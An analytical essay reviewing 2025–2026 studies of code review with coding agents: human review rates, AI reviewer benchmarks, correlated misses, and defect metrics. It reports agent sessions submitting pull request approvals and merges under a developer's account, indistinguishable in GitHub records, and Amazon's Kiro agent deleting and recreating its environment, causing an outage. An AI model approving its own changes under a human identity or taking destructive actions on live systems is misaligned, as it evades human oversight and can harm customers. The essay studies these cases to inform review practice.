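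Many open-source projects have one maintainer and never had code review. If that maintainer starts using an agent, her changes will appear in the statistics as unreviewed AI code, even though the agent didn't replace a reviewer. The 391 Java projects in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) were mostly small, with a median of three stars and three people who had ever opened a pull request. Changes made with agents were longer than human-written ones but merged sooner, after a median of 0.6 hours compared with 9.7. Someone working alone with an agent can merge as soon as the tests pass, so the gap partly reflects who uses agents and how they work.

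*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged changes that a developer had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Adding up its counts gives about 20 per cent for changes made without AI. The same caution applies to this comparison, because the two groups don't come from matched projects. Duma and colleagues found almost no difference in human participation within the same projects.

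The result also depends on what counts as review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses the same 33,596 pull requests as Duma and colleagues. It reports that 39.7 per cent received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but only 24.2 per cent received a formal review.

People skip review of their own work too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes for slow code that agents and people had submitted to the same projects. Among fixes that nobody else had approved, 61 per cent of the human-written ones were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12 per cent of the agents'. In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled without approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, a colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

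Duma and colleagues' pull requests date from before August 2025, and review habits have also changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written changes with no review fell from over 50 per cent in the first half of 2025 to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 per cent for human-written changes. In May 2025, 34 per cent of the projects that received agent-written changes merged all of them without review. By February 2026, 13 per cent did. Agarwal and colleagues averaged within each project before combining the results, so a few busy projects can't have produced the trend. AI reviewers may account for part of the decline, since their use was spreading over the same months.

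The evidence that agents have caused more open-source code to be merged without human review is weak. The company's records are more convincing, because its engineers had been reviewing nearly 90% of one another's changes before the company adopted agents.

### When the only reader is the person who prompted the agent

The evidence that one person handles most agent-written changes is much stronger. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) studied 25,264 such changes from May to July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that a single developer reviewed the agent's work and made any repairs in 78.9 per cent of cases. The figure is close to 90 per cent when it includes cases in which one person reviewed the work and left it unchanged.

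One-person projects explain only part of this. About two thirds of the 2,361 projects had at least 16 contributors, and review by several people was rare in projects of every size. But Raida and Hou counted anyone who had ever contributed a change to the main code, so a project with 16 contributors may have had only one or two active that summer.

Even in the busiest small projects, with more than 30 agent-written pull requests in three months, most pull requests still went through one person, Raida told Help Net Security. Projects merged 81.2 per cent of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3 per cent of those that several people handled. These rates are weak evidence about whether a second reader helps, because the lone developers mostly worked on new features and the groups mostly on fixes. Raida and Hou also had no data on which merged changes later needed repair.

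In many of these cases, the lone developer is probably the person who prompted the agent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that the same account submitted and merged 77.5 per cent of merged agent-written pull requests and 57.6 per cent of merged human-written ones.

Statistics on which accounts open and merge pull requests are hard to interpret, because agents don't all use the same kind of account. GitHub's Copilot and the coding agent Devin open pull requests under their own accounts, while OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Cursor use the account of the developer who launched them. If a developer prompts an agent, reads the result and merges it, the record shows a person merging a bot's change when the agent is Copilot, but a person merging her own change when it is Codex.

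The tools also differ in how much review happens in public. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual check of 364 merged agent-written pull requests, 79 per cent of which showed no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. Feedback or reviewer edits appeared in 29 of the 49 pull requests from Copilot but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Codex users may approve nearly everything at once, or they may correct the agent in a private session and open the pull request only when they are satisfied.

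Human comments on agent-written changes are often instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check. Duma and colleagues put 26 per cent of the human comments on these changes in this category, compared with 1.6 per cent on human-written changes in the same projects. A developer who tells an agent to fix something may have studied the code, or may only have seen that a test failed.

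In the open-source data, agent-written changes usually have at most one human reader. Human authors also merged their own work in more than half of cases, so the data don't show that most of the agent-written changes would have had two readers if a person had written them.

### Faster decisions without better review

The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Small projects can't explain its results, because each project had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each of three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after reviewers based on language models arrived, and after AI agents arrived that could also search the project and run tools.

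Reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone, both in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually and in those that moved quickly to agents. No combination of people and AI consistently beat people alone on both speed and quality, and most did worse on quality.

Both measures have problems. Zhong and colleagues define speed as the time to a decision divided by the thousands of lines changed. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10 days per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line change that takes five days scores 5. The second counts as twice as fast, even though its author waited five times as long. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so this definition could account for part of the apparent gain in speed.

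"Quality" here means the absence of six warning signs, known as review smells: a decision that takes more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, more than three rounds of requested changes, a description with no context, a reviewer who handles at least half of one author's changes, and no reviewer besides the author. None of these measures defects. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request will trigger the repeat-reviewer warning whether its comments are good or bad, while a change that only an AI has reviewed doesn't count as lacking review. The study is evidence that speed and good process don't always go together, but it can't show how many people stopped reviewing code.

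An earlier study by Zhong's group suggests that people who do review an agent's code spend more effort on it. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the study found that in 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At the company with the productivity target, AI-written and human-written changes went through about the same number of rounds, but the AI-written ones received more comments. Neither result fits the idea that reviewers generally trust agents and approve whatever they write.

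### Approvals that an agent submitted

These studies mostly assume that a person took every action recorded under their account. On that assumption, agents have very little authority over what enters the shared code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports that for tools whose agents opened at least 96 per cent of the pull requests, agents authorised fewer than 0.1 per cent of merges.

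*Who Approved This?* (2026) shows that the account name on an approval or merge can be misleading. Its author, who led development at a financial technology start-up, compared GitHub's records with transcripts of the agents' sessions. During a period when changes needed approval, agent sessions submitted all 86 pull request approvals recorded under the author's account. Agent sessions also issued 262 of the 317 merges under that account and switched on automatic merging for another 24.

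The lead may have read some of those changes before telling the agent to approve them, so the transcripts don't prove that nobody looked. This is also one person's practice at one small company. But anyone relying on GitHub's approval records, including a researcher counting human reviews, couldn't tell the agent's approvals from the lead's own. In their study, He and colleagues filtered out bot accounts and templated machine comments, but a silent approval from an agent using a developer's login would probably pass both filters. If that happened often at the company they studied, people reviewed fewer than 68 per cent of its changes.

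## What AI reviewers catch and whether they miss what AI authors miss

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviews outnumbered human ones by April 2026. Whether they make up for the lighter human reviews depends on how many defects they find and, when an AI also wrote the code, on whether the AI reviewer misses the same defects as the author.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends the diff to a language model once and posts the reply as comments, so it couldn't catch the shop's invoice fault. More capable reviewers are agents, which can open other files, search the code base and run programs before they comment.

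Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did when they reviewed changes through Copilot's command-line tool. Each model got a copy of the project, the change, and the author's title and description. The models usually began with the diff and the project's history. They spent 75 per cent of their steps reading and searching files, and only 8 per cent running code. Running code sometimes exposed bugs that other models had missed. In one review, Claude Opus 5 tried a video downloader's code on nine archived web pages and reported that it worked for only two. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average.

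The agent then lists its findings, with the most serious first. It can criticise and revise its own list, or several agents can review the change separately while another merges their lists. Agents can also vote on each finding, as in the Claude Code team's process. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou describes having each of several agents attack his change from a different angle. He says they share blind spots because they share a base model, and that he still has to dismiss false alarms.

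### How many known bugs they find

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a benchmark of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contains one bug that people found and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, somebody reported the bug afterwards, and the researchers traced it to the change with SZZ, the method used in the Mozilla study. Because SZZ often identifies the wrong change, they had a language model check 1,168 of its matches, and the model rejected 37 per cent. The researchers then examined 40 of the finished benchmark's tasks by hand and judged 37 valid.

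The agents weren't told that the change contained a bug. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) decided by majority whether any of the agent's top five findings described it, so Opus 4.8 had one of the three votes on its own reviews:

| Model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 6.3 |
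| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 33% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 2.9 |

Opus 5 found 72 per cent of the bugs, averaged over the two kinds, and Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 48 per cent. Results for AI reviewers therefore go out of date quickly. The newest models tested date from July 2026, and later ones may do better.

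Yang and colleagues also state that people alone catch 50 per cent of these bugs. That figure comes from the researchers' choice of 500 bugs that people had found before the merge and 500 that they found later, so it isn't a measured catch rate. The 72 per cent for Opus 5 may be too high, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder to spot.

The models may also have seen some of these projects' bug reports and fixes in training. To avoid this, the researchers built another 800 tasks from two private code bases at a large company. Detection was up to 25.5 per cent lower on these tasks. Only 23 per cent of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46 per cent of the public ones, but this explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have had trouble with unfamiliar code or remembered some of the public bugs.

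Agents were worse at finding bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in changes that were themselves bug fixes. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 96 per cent of reviews but correctly described the bug in only 56 per cent, so most of the bugs they missed were in files they had opened. In the shop example, an agent might open the invoice program and still not realise that its discount rule should have changed too. Text inside a change can also mislead an AI reviewer.

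### Why other benchmarks give lower figures

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best reviewers tested caught only about a third of known defects. The researchers took problems from SWE-bench Verified and traced each one to the pull request that had last touched the faulty lines. Claude Opus 4.5 removed problems it judged impossible to infer from the code, and the researchers kept only those they could trace to a single pull request, which left 174 defects from 11 Python projects.

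GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which criticised and revised their own reviews, found 33 and 34 per cent of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8 per cent. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people review code but shouldn't decide what gets merged.

The gap between these results and the 72 per cent for Opus 5 comes partly from the choice of models. Pereira and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2 and no Claude model as a reviewer. GPT-5-mini appears in both benchmarks and, on bugs that people found after the merge, scored 33 per cent in one and 34 per cent in the other. The match may be partly luck, since the two teams ran the model differently, but it suggests that the benchmarks don't really contradict each other.

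Some of their 174 tasks may also be impossible, because the change the agent reviews may not contain the bug it is meant to find. They traced defects in much the same way as Yang and colleagues, but their published procedure has no step to check whether the earlier change caused the defect.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead counts an issue as real if a human reviewer raised it. It reports that current tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review, identified about 40 per cent of these issues. According to Yang and colleagues, the benchmark turns each human comment into a test, then checks whether a coding agent that has read the AI review can fix the code well enough to pass. The benchmark therefore measures how far AI reviewers agree with human ones, and gives an AI reviewer no credit for finding a serious bug that the human missed.

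Real reviews often take several rounds, with the code changing between them. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviewers under these conditions and found that two ready-made ones consistently missed many defects. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the better models in that test, but neither is among the strongest now.

### How often they raise false alarms

Nobody has a reliable false-alarm rate for the strongest AI reviewers. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 made about six findings per change, at most one of which was the known bug. The researchers didn't check whether the others were real bugs, minor remarks or mistakes. A team with 30 changes a day would get about 190 findings, and reading each for two minutes would take more than six hours.

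Pereira and colleagues measured how many comments were useful, counting sound advice about style as well as reports of real defects. Language models judged 78 per cent of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, though it found only 8 per cent of the known defects. The share of comments judged useful was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-5.2, though the two found almost the same share of defects.

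These judgements are uncertain. When three experienced developers labelled 60 reviews by GPT-5.2, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means full agreement. If experts disagree this much about whether a comment is useful, a figure such as 78 per cent depends heavily on who judges the comments.

An AI reviewer can also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often misjudged correct code as violating its requirements, and that more detailed instructions could make this worse. In an example from *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each listed four types of security weakness in a program that consisted of one harmless line writing a message to an error log. The instructions probably encouraged this, since they included "You must find security issues in the code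 snippet below".

False alarms matter more when defects are rare, and the benchmarks by Yang and Pereira can't show this because every change in them contains a known bug. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 72 per cent of defective changes and 10 per cent of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, it flags 144 of those and 80 sound ones, so 64 per cent of its warnings are right. If only 20 are defective, it flags about 14 of those and 98 sound ones, so 13 per cent of its warnings are right. Developers who see mostly wrong warnings will probably start to ignore them.

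Filtering out weak findings reduces this problem but can hide real bugs. Yang and colleagues normally instructed the models to report only important findings. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a more complete list instead, the share of known bugs that appeared in its top five findings rose from 57 to 63 per cent, at about the same cost. Its average list grew from 3.1 findings to 4.6. Opus 5, which already wrote long lists, gained almost nothing.

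### When two reviewers miss the same defects

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one missed. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of defects that two reviewers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share that both miss is

missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √[m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂)]

If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of defects and their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of defects get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 per cent. The second reviewer then finds 70 per cent of all defects, but only 35 per cent of those the first missed.

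The worry that separately written programs, and by extension separate reviewers, share mistakes goes back to an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. On a further million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from the same few geometric calculations.

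*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 48 of their programs passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of the million test cases, at least two of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An AI reviewer may therefore misread an unclear request in the same way as the AI author and miss the error.

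Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, and a group of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. So correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion but don't eliminate it.

The benefit also depends on which models a team combines. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the votes achieved less than 30 per cent of that improvement.

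*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. If this holds for code review, better models will miss fewer defects, but the defects they miss will overlap more.

How a team combines answers from several models also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on law questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A code review system that drops findings without majority support could lose correct findings in the same way, although this test was on law and gave weak models the same vote as strong ones.

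### How often AI reviewers miss the same flaws

Belozerov and colleagues tested this more directly by having models review code instead of writing it. They took C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, ran automatic scanners on it, and confirmed 56 security flaws by hand. In September 2025 they asked three models to find the flaws. GPT-4.1 missed 10, GPT-5 missed 12, and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 11.

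The paper lists the result for every flaw, so one can calculate how often the models missed the same ones. All three missed the same 6 flaws, whereas they would have shared less than one on average if their misses had been independent. The correlation between misses was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1, and 0.51 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Adding Opus 4.1 to GPT-4.1 would have cut missed flaws from 10 to only 8, compared with about 2 if their misses had been independent.

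The sample is small. Of the 6 shared misses, two pairs each look like copies of a single flaw, and another miss was irrelevant code that a security reviewer might reasonably ignore. Even if each pair counts once, the three models missed 4 flaws in common, which is still far more than expected by chance. In this sample, using a model from another company didn't make the misses reliably more independent.

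Yang and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for a person and an AI. Opus 5 found 80 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64 per cent of those they had missed until later, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. The two kinds of bug may differ in other ways, and the studies used different models and tasks, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and AI second reviewers. But it gives some support to the argument that a person is a more independent check on an AI than another AI is.

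### Whether flaws in AI-written code are harder for AI to find

Belozerov and colleagues also compared flaws in code that users had supplied with flaws in code that ChatGPT had written. They conclude that the 2025 models did slightly better on the users' code. Their list of individual flaws doesn't support this:

| Model | Found in users' code | Found in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
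| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

According to the paper's summary, GPT-4.1 found 22 flaws in the users' code, but the list shows 20, and only 20 fits the paper's total of 46. With that correction, two of the three models did better on AI-written code. Together, the three models found about the same share of the flaws in users' code (80 per cent) as in AI-written code (81 per cent).

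In an earlier round in October 2024, GPT-4o found 8 of 10 flaws in users' code but only 10 of 22 in AI-written code. The newer models may have improved, but the researchers had put their paper and data online in the meantime, so the models could have learned some of the answers in training.

The comparison also provides little evidence about agents that review their own work, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote most of the AI code and newer models reviewed it. Some of the "users' code" may also have come from an AI, since people often paste in code from elsewhere.

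*Broken by Default* (2026) had models review their own code. Its seven models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote code with security flaws 56 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked models to review 89 of their own flaws that a mathematical proof had confirmed, the models recognised 70, or 79 per cent. A model can therefore often spot in review a mistake it made when writing the code, probably because the request to review directs its attention to security.

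This is good evidence for having an agent check its own code for well-known security flaws, but it isn't much evidence about misread requests, such as the one about delivery costs in the shop example.

None of these studies tested today's strongest models on defects that today's coding agents put into real pull requests. A team could run such a test by collecting agent-written changes that later needed a bug fix. The model that wrote the changes, a model from another company and a colleague would each review the original versions, and the team would compare which defects they miss.

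### Whether more AI reviewers help

Monperrus proposed running several agents with different models, and Yang and colleagues tested a similar approach. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol placed 57 per cent of the known bugs among its top five findings. When an agent merged three reviews by Sol, the figure was 61 per cent. Merging reviews by Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 60 per cent. Each merged review cost more than three times as much as a single review.

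If three reviews by Sol had missed bugs independently, together they would have found about 91 per cent of the bugs. The shortfall suggests that they mostly missed the same ones. But the final lists contained fewer than four findings on average, so some of the shortfall may come from the merging agent throwing out correct findings that only one reviewer had made.

On these figures, a team would do better to switch to a stronger model or ask for a fuller list before paying for more reviewers. Opus 5 alone found more bugs than any of the groups, for less than half the price.

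### What AI comments do to a human reviewer

Yang and colleagues estimate that a team acting on both human and AI reviews would catch 82 per cent of the bugs in the benchmark, if each kind of reviewer found the same bugs as before. Agents were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems but worse at finding maintainability issues.

The estimate assumes that people review just as carefully after reading the AI's comments, which they may not. Tufano and co-authors tested this in a controlled experiment with expert developers. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, which doesn't name the model, developers given AI-written reviews focused on the places the AI had commented on. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They took just as long and were no more confident in their reviews.

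The reviews in that experiment may have come from a model much weaker than Opus 5, and a better list of AI findings could well help people find serious bugs. But it could also tempt them to look no further. If people only checked the AI's findings, the combined catch rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark would be at most 72 per cent, not 82. Teams could reduce that risk by having the reviewer read the change and write down her concerns before she sees the AI's comments.

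Danjou divides the work differently. He no longer reads most changes line by line, but makes a final pass to check whether they fit things the agents couldn't know, such as why a customer left or what colleagues agreed in a chat. In the shop example, this pass could catch the delivery misreading but probably not the second copy of the discount rule.

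## Whether more defects now reach users

If people review a smaller share of changes and AI reviewers only partly make up for it, more defects should reach users. More would also reach users even if the checks were as good as before, because there is more code. Most published failure figures don't separate these two causes.

### What each measure misses

To judge whether more defects reach users, companies mainly use the revert rate, the change failure rate, the number of incidents, and the number of later bug fixes. None of these measures includes defects that nobody has noticed.

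The revert rate also doesn't count defects that a team fixes with a new change instead of a revert. Coding agents could make such fixes more common, because a team has less reason to revert the faulty change first if its agent can write a fix in five minutes.

The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure needing urgent repair. It depends heavily on how many changes a team puts in each release. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, two of them faulty, and releases them in ten batches of ten. If the faulty changes are in different batches, two of the ten releases fail, a rate of 20 per cent. If the team releases every change separately, the same two faults produce a rate of 2 per cent.

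Incidents are failures serious enough for a company to log, such as an outage. They are closer to actual harm, but some have nothing to do with code, and companies set different thresholds for logging them. The online shop's wrong invoices might never count as an incident.

Counting later bug fixes captures smaller defects, but the fixes take a long time to appear. Suppose users find half of the remaining defects every six months. After 18 months, they have found about 88 of the 100 defects in an old batch of code. A newer batch has 170 defects, but after six months users have found only 85, so it looks slightly better. To avoid this mistake, a team has to compare batches at the same age.

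Security flaws can take the longest to surface because the software still works normally, so the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people look. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites a report by the security company Black Duck in which the average number of known vulnerabilities per code base rose from 280 to 581 in a year. Better searching and more code could each explain part of that rise.

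### Surveys of speed and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams about their releases for more than a decade. Its 2025 report, by DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Teams that used more AI delivered software faster, but their releases were less stable. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey suggest this is partly because developers often use the time they save writing code to check it.

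The effects were modest. Nathan Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the researchers measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the respondents differ from one another. DORA's chart of the effects goes up to only 0.20. If, for example, 5 per cent of the average team's releases failed, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 would raise the failure rate to 5.4 per cent.

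The survey shows an association, but the teams that used the most AI may already have had less stable releases. Respondents also described their own teams, and some may not have known how often releases failed.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25-point rise in AI adoption went with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability. In 2025, the link with throughput turned positive, but the link with stability stayed negative. That consistency makes the link with instability somewhat more credible, but it doesn't show whether the problem grew. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that DORA changed its measures in 2025, which makes them hard to compare over time.

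*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA cancelled its 2026 survey and annual report, so there is no survey from that year to settle whether more defects now reach users. Circei runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and he warns that companies like his will now supply most of the benchmarks.

One such company, DX, found that failure rates had become more volatile. Its *State of AI impact in engineering* reports that many organisations now see swings of 3 percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4 per cent. DX thinks AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. An average would hide such swings. If half the companies went from 4 to 7 per cent and the other half from 4 to 1, the average would still be 4.

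### The claim that incidents per change have tripled

The most alarming figures come from *The Acceleration Whiplash*, a 2026 report by Faros. Faros sells software for monitoring AI use and engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in persuading managers that they need to measure these things. It examined what happened as teams moved from low to high AI adoption, using two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Such records are better evidence than people's impressions.

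Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 per cent and incidents per month by 57.9 per cent. Bugs per developer rose by 54 per cent and bugs per pull request by 28.7 per cent. Faros defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users. It cautions that the figure for incidents per pull request is a ratio, not a probability, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents have other causes.

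The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9 per cent and incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times the earlier level, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros (2026) reports that the rate at which developers merged pull requests rose by 16.2 per cent. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36 per cent.

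One possible explanation is that Faros averaged the ratios of individual teams, which gives small teams as much weight as large ones. Suppose two teams both start with one incident for every ten pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large team | 10 incidents, 100 pull requests | 20 incidents, 200 pull requests |
| Small team | 1 incident, 10 pull requests | 5 incidents, 10 pull requests |
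| Average of the two ratios | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All incidents ÷ all pull requests | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The average of the ratios triples, but the two teams' combined incidents per pull request rise by only 19 per cent. The two incident figures may also cover different groups of teams. Either way, 242.7 per cent is a poor estimate of how much riskier a typical change has become.

The bug figures are more consistent with each other. A 54 per cent rise per developer and a 28.7 per cent rise per pull request imply that each developer merged about 20 per cent more pull requests, close to the 16.2 per cent that Faros reports. Pull requests also grew in size by 51.3 per cent. If these averages can be combined, bugs per line fell by about 15 per cent, and bugs per developer rose because each developer produced much more code.

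Faros also found that 31 per cent more pull requests merged without review. That could have contributed to the incidents, but both could also have risen because teams were producing more code. To separate these explanations, one would have to know whether the unreviewed changes were the ones that failed, and compare their failure rate with that of reviewed changes of similar size and risk.

### Figures credited to the wrong source

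Faros and DORA measure similar things, so people often mix up their results. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) attributes the 242 per cent rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI. The number matches Faros's measurement and did not come from a DORA survey.

The same post says the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5 to 6 per cent after companies adopt AI. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, these figures come from a worked example in the report's calculator. The example is useful for planning, but nobody observed the rise. In it, a company with 500 technical staff goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and failures would rise from 2.5 a year to about 3.4. At four hours of downtime each and $100,000 an hour, the additional failures would cost $344,000 a year.

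Bristowe's *Code review is theater now* makes the same mistake with older figures. It cites a "2026 DORA report" for the finding that developers complete 21 per cent more tasks and merge 98 per cent more pull requests. Those numbers come from Faros's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Bristowe then combines them with the 2026 incident figure to conclude that companies have doubled their merge rates while breaking things three times as often. No single data set supports that conclusion, since the merge rate in the 2026 study rose by only 16.2 per cent.

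Another error exaggerates the number of defects. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%". Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* shows that these figures are two separate increases in bugs per developer, 9 per cent in the 2025 data and 54 per cent in the 2026 data. Faros calls this an acceleration, but the later study covered about twice as many developers, so some of the difference may come from which companies it included.

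| Figure | Where it comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 21% more tasks, 98% more pull requests | Faros, 2025 | Teams with high AI adoption |
| 242.7% more incidents per pull request | Faros, 2026 | Teams moving from low to high adoption |
| Change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% | DORA, 2026 | An assumption in a calculator |
| 1.7 times as many issues | CodeRabbit, 2025 | Problems found in pull requests |

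The last figure in the table comes from CodeRabbit, which also sponsored LeadDev's survey. It sells AI code review, so it gains if companies believe that AI-written code needs more checking. Osmani reports that it compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. The AI-assisted ones had about 1.7 times as many issues, including 75 per cent more logic and correctness problems and more than three times as many readability problems. These were problems in proposed changes, and reviewers or tests might have caught many of them, so the figure measures how much work those checks have to do rather than how many defects get past them.

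### More code than releases

More code should produce more escaped defects only to the extent that it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. With those increases, each release would have about 2.2 times as much activity behind it. Some of that activity may be rework or code that never ships. But if most of it ships, each release contains more changes, and a team with an unchanged failure rate per change would see more failures per release.

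Extra code can also make a program harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a 2025 study by He and co-authors, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply at first but the gain soon faded, while increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers lasted. Most such warnings are not escaped defects. But reviewers take longer to understand complicated code, so accepting a lot of it now may make a project's later changes harder to check.

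### An outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service run by Amazon's cloud business had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

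Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to user error in setting access permissions broader than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in a single region. Afterwards, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

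Both explanations can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Either way, a second person might have stopped it, and Amazon's new rule suggests the company saw some value in having one. But the deletion was a change to a running system, not a pull request, so it is better evidence for separation of duties than for reading every line of code. The incident also can't show that such outages have become more common. Outages happened before agents, and journalists are more likely to report one if an AI was involved.

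### Why failure rates rise in some companies and fall in others

The share of pull requests undone by a later one fell slightly at the company whose technology chief asked engineers to double their output, and the Claude Code team reported a larger fall. Several differences between the companies and the studies could explain why these results seem to contradict those from DORA and Faros.

The models improved quickly. DORA's survey dates from 2025 and Faros's records go back two years, whereas the Claude Code team's failure rate fell between June and September 2026. If agents make fewer mistakes and AI reviewers find more of them, the failure rate could fall even while people read less of the code. If this is the main explanation, newer surveys should show a weaker link between AI use and instability.

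Companies also differ in how they test and release software. A company that installs a coding agent but still has few tests and releases everything to all customers at once has fewer chances than the Claude Code team to catch a defect that its reviewers missed. DeBellis and colleagues similarly argue that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. But Osmani reports that Faros found teams with mature engineering practices were hit just as hard as the others, which fits this argument less well. The two studies may have defined good practice differently, or the volume of changes may have overwhelmed even well-run teams.

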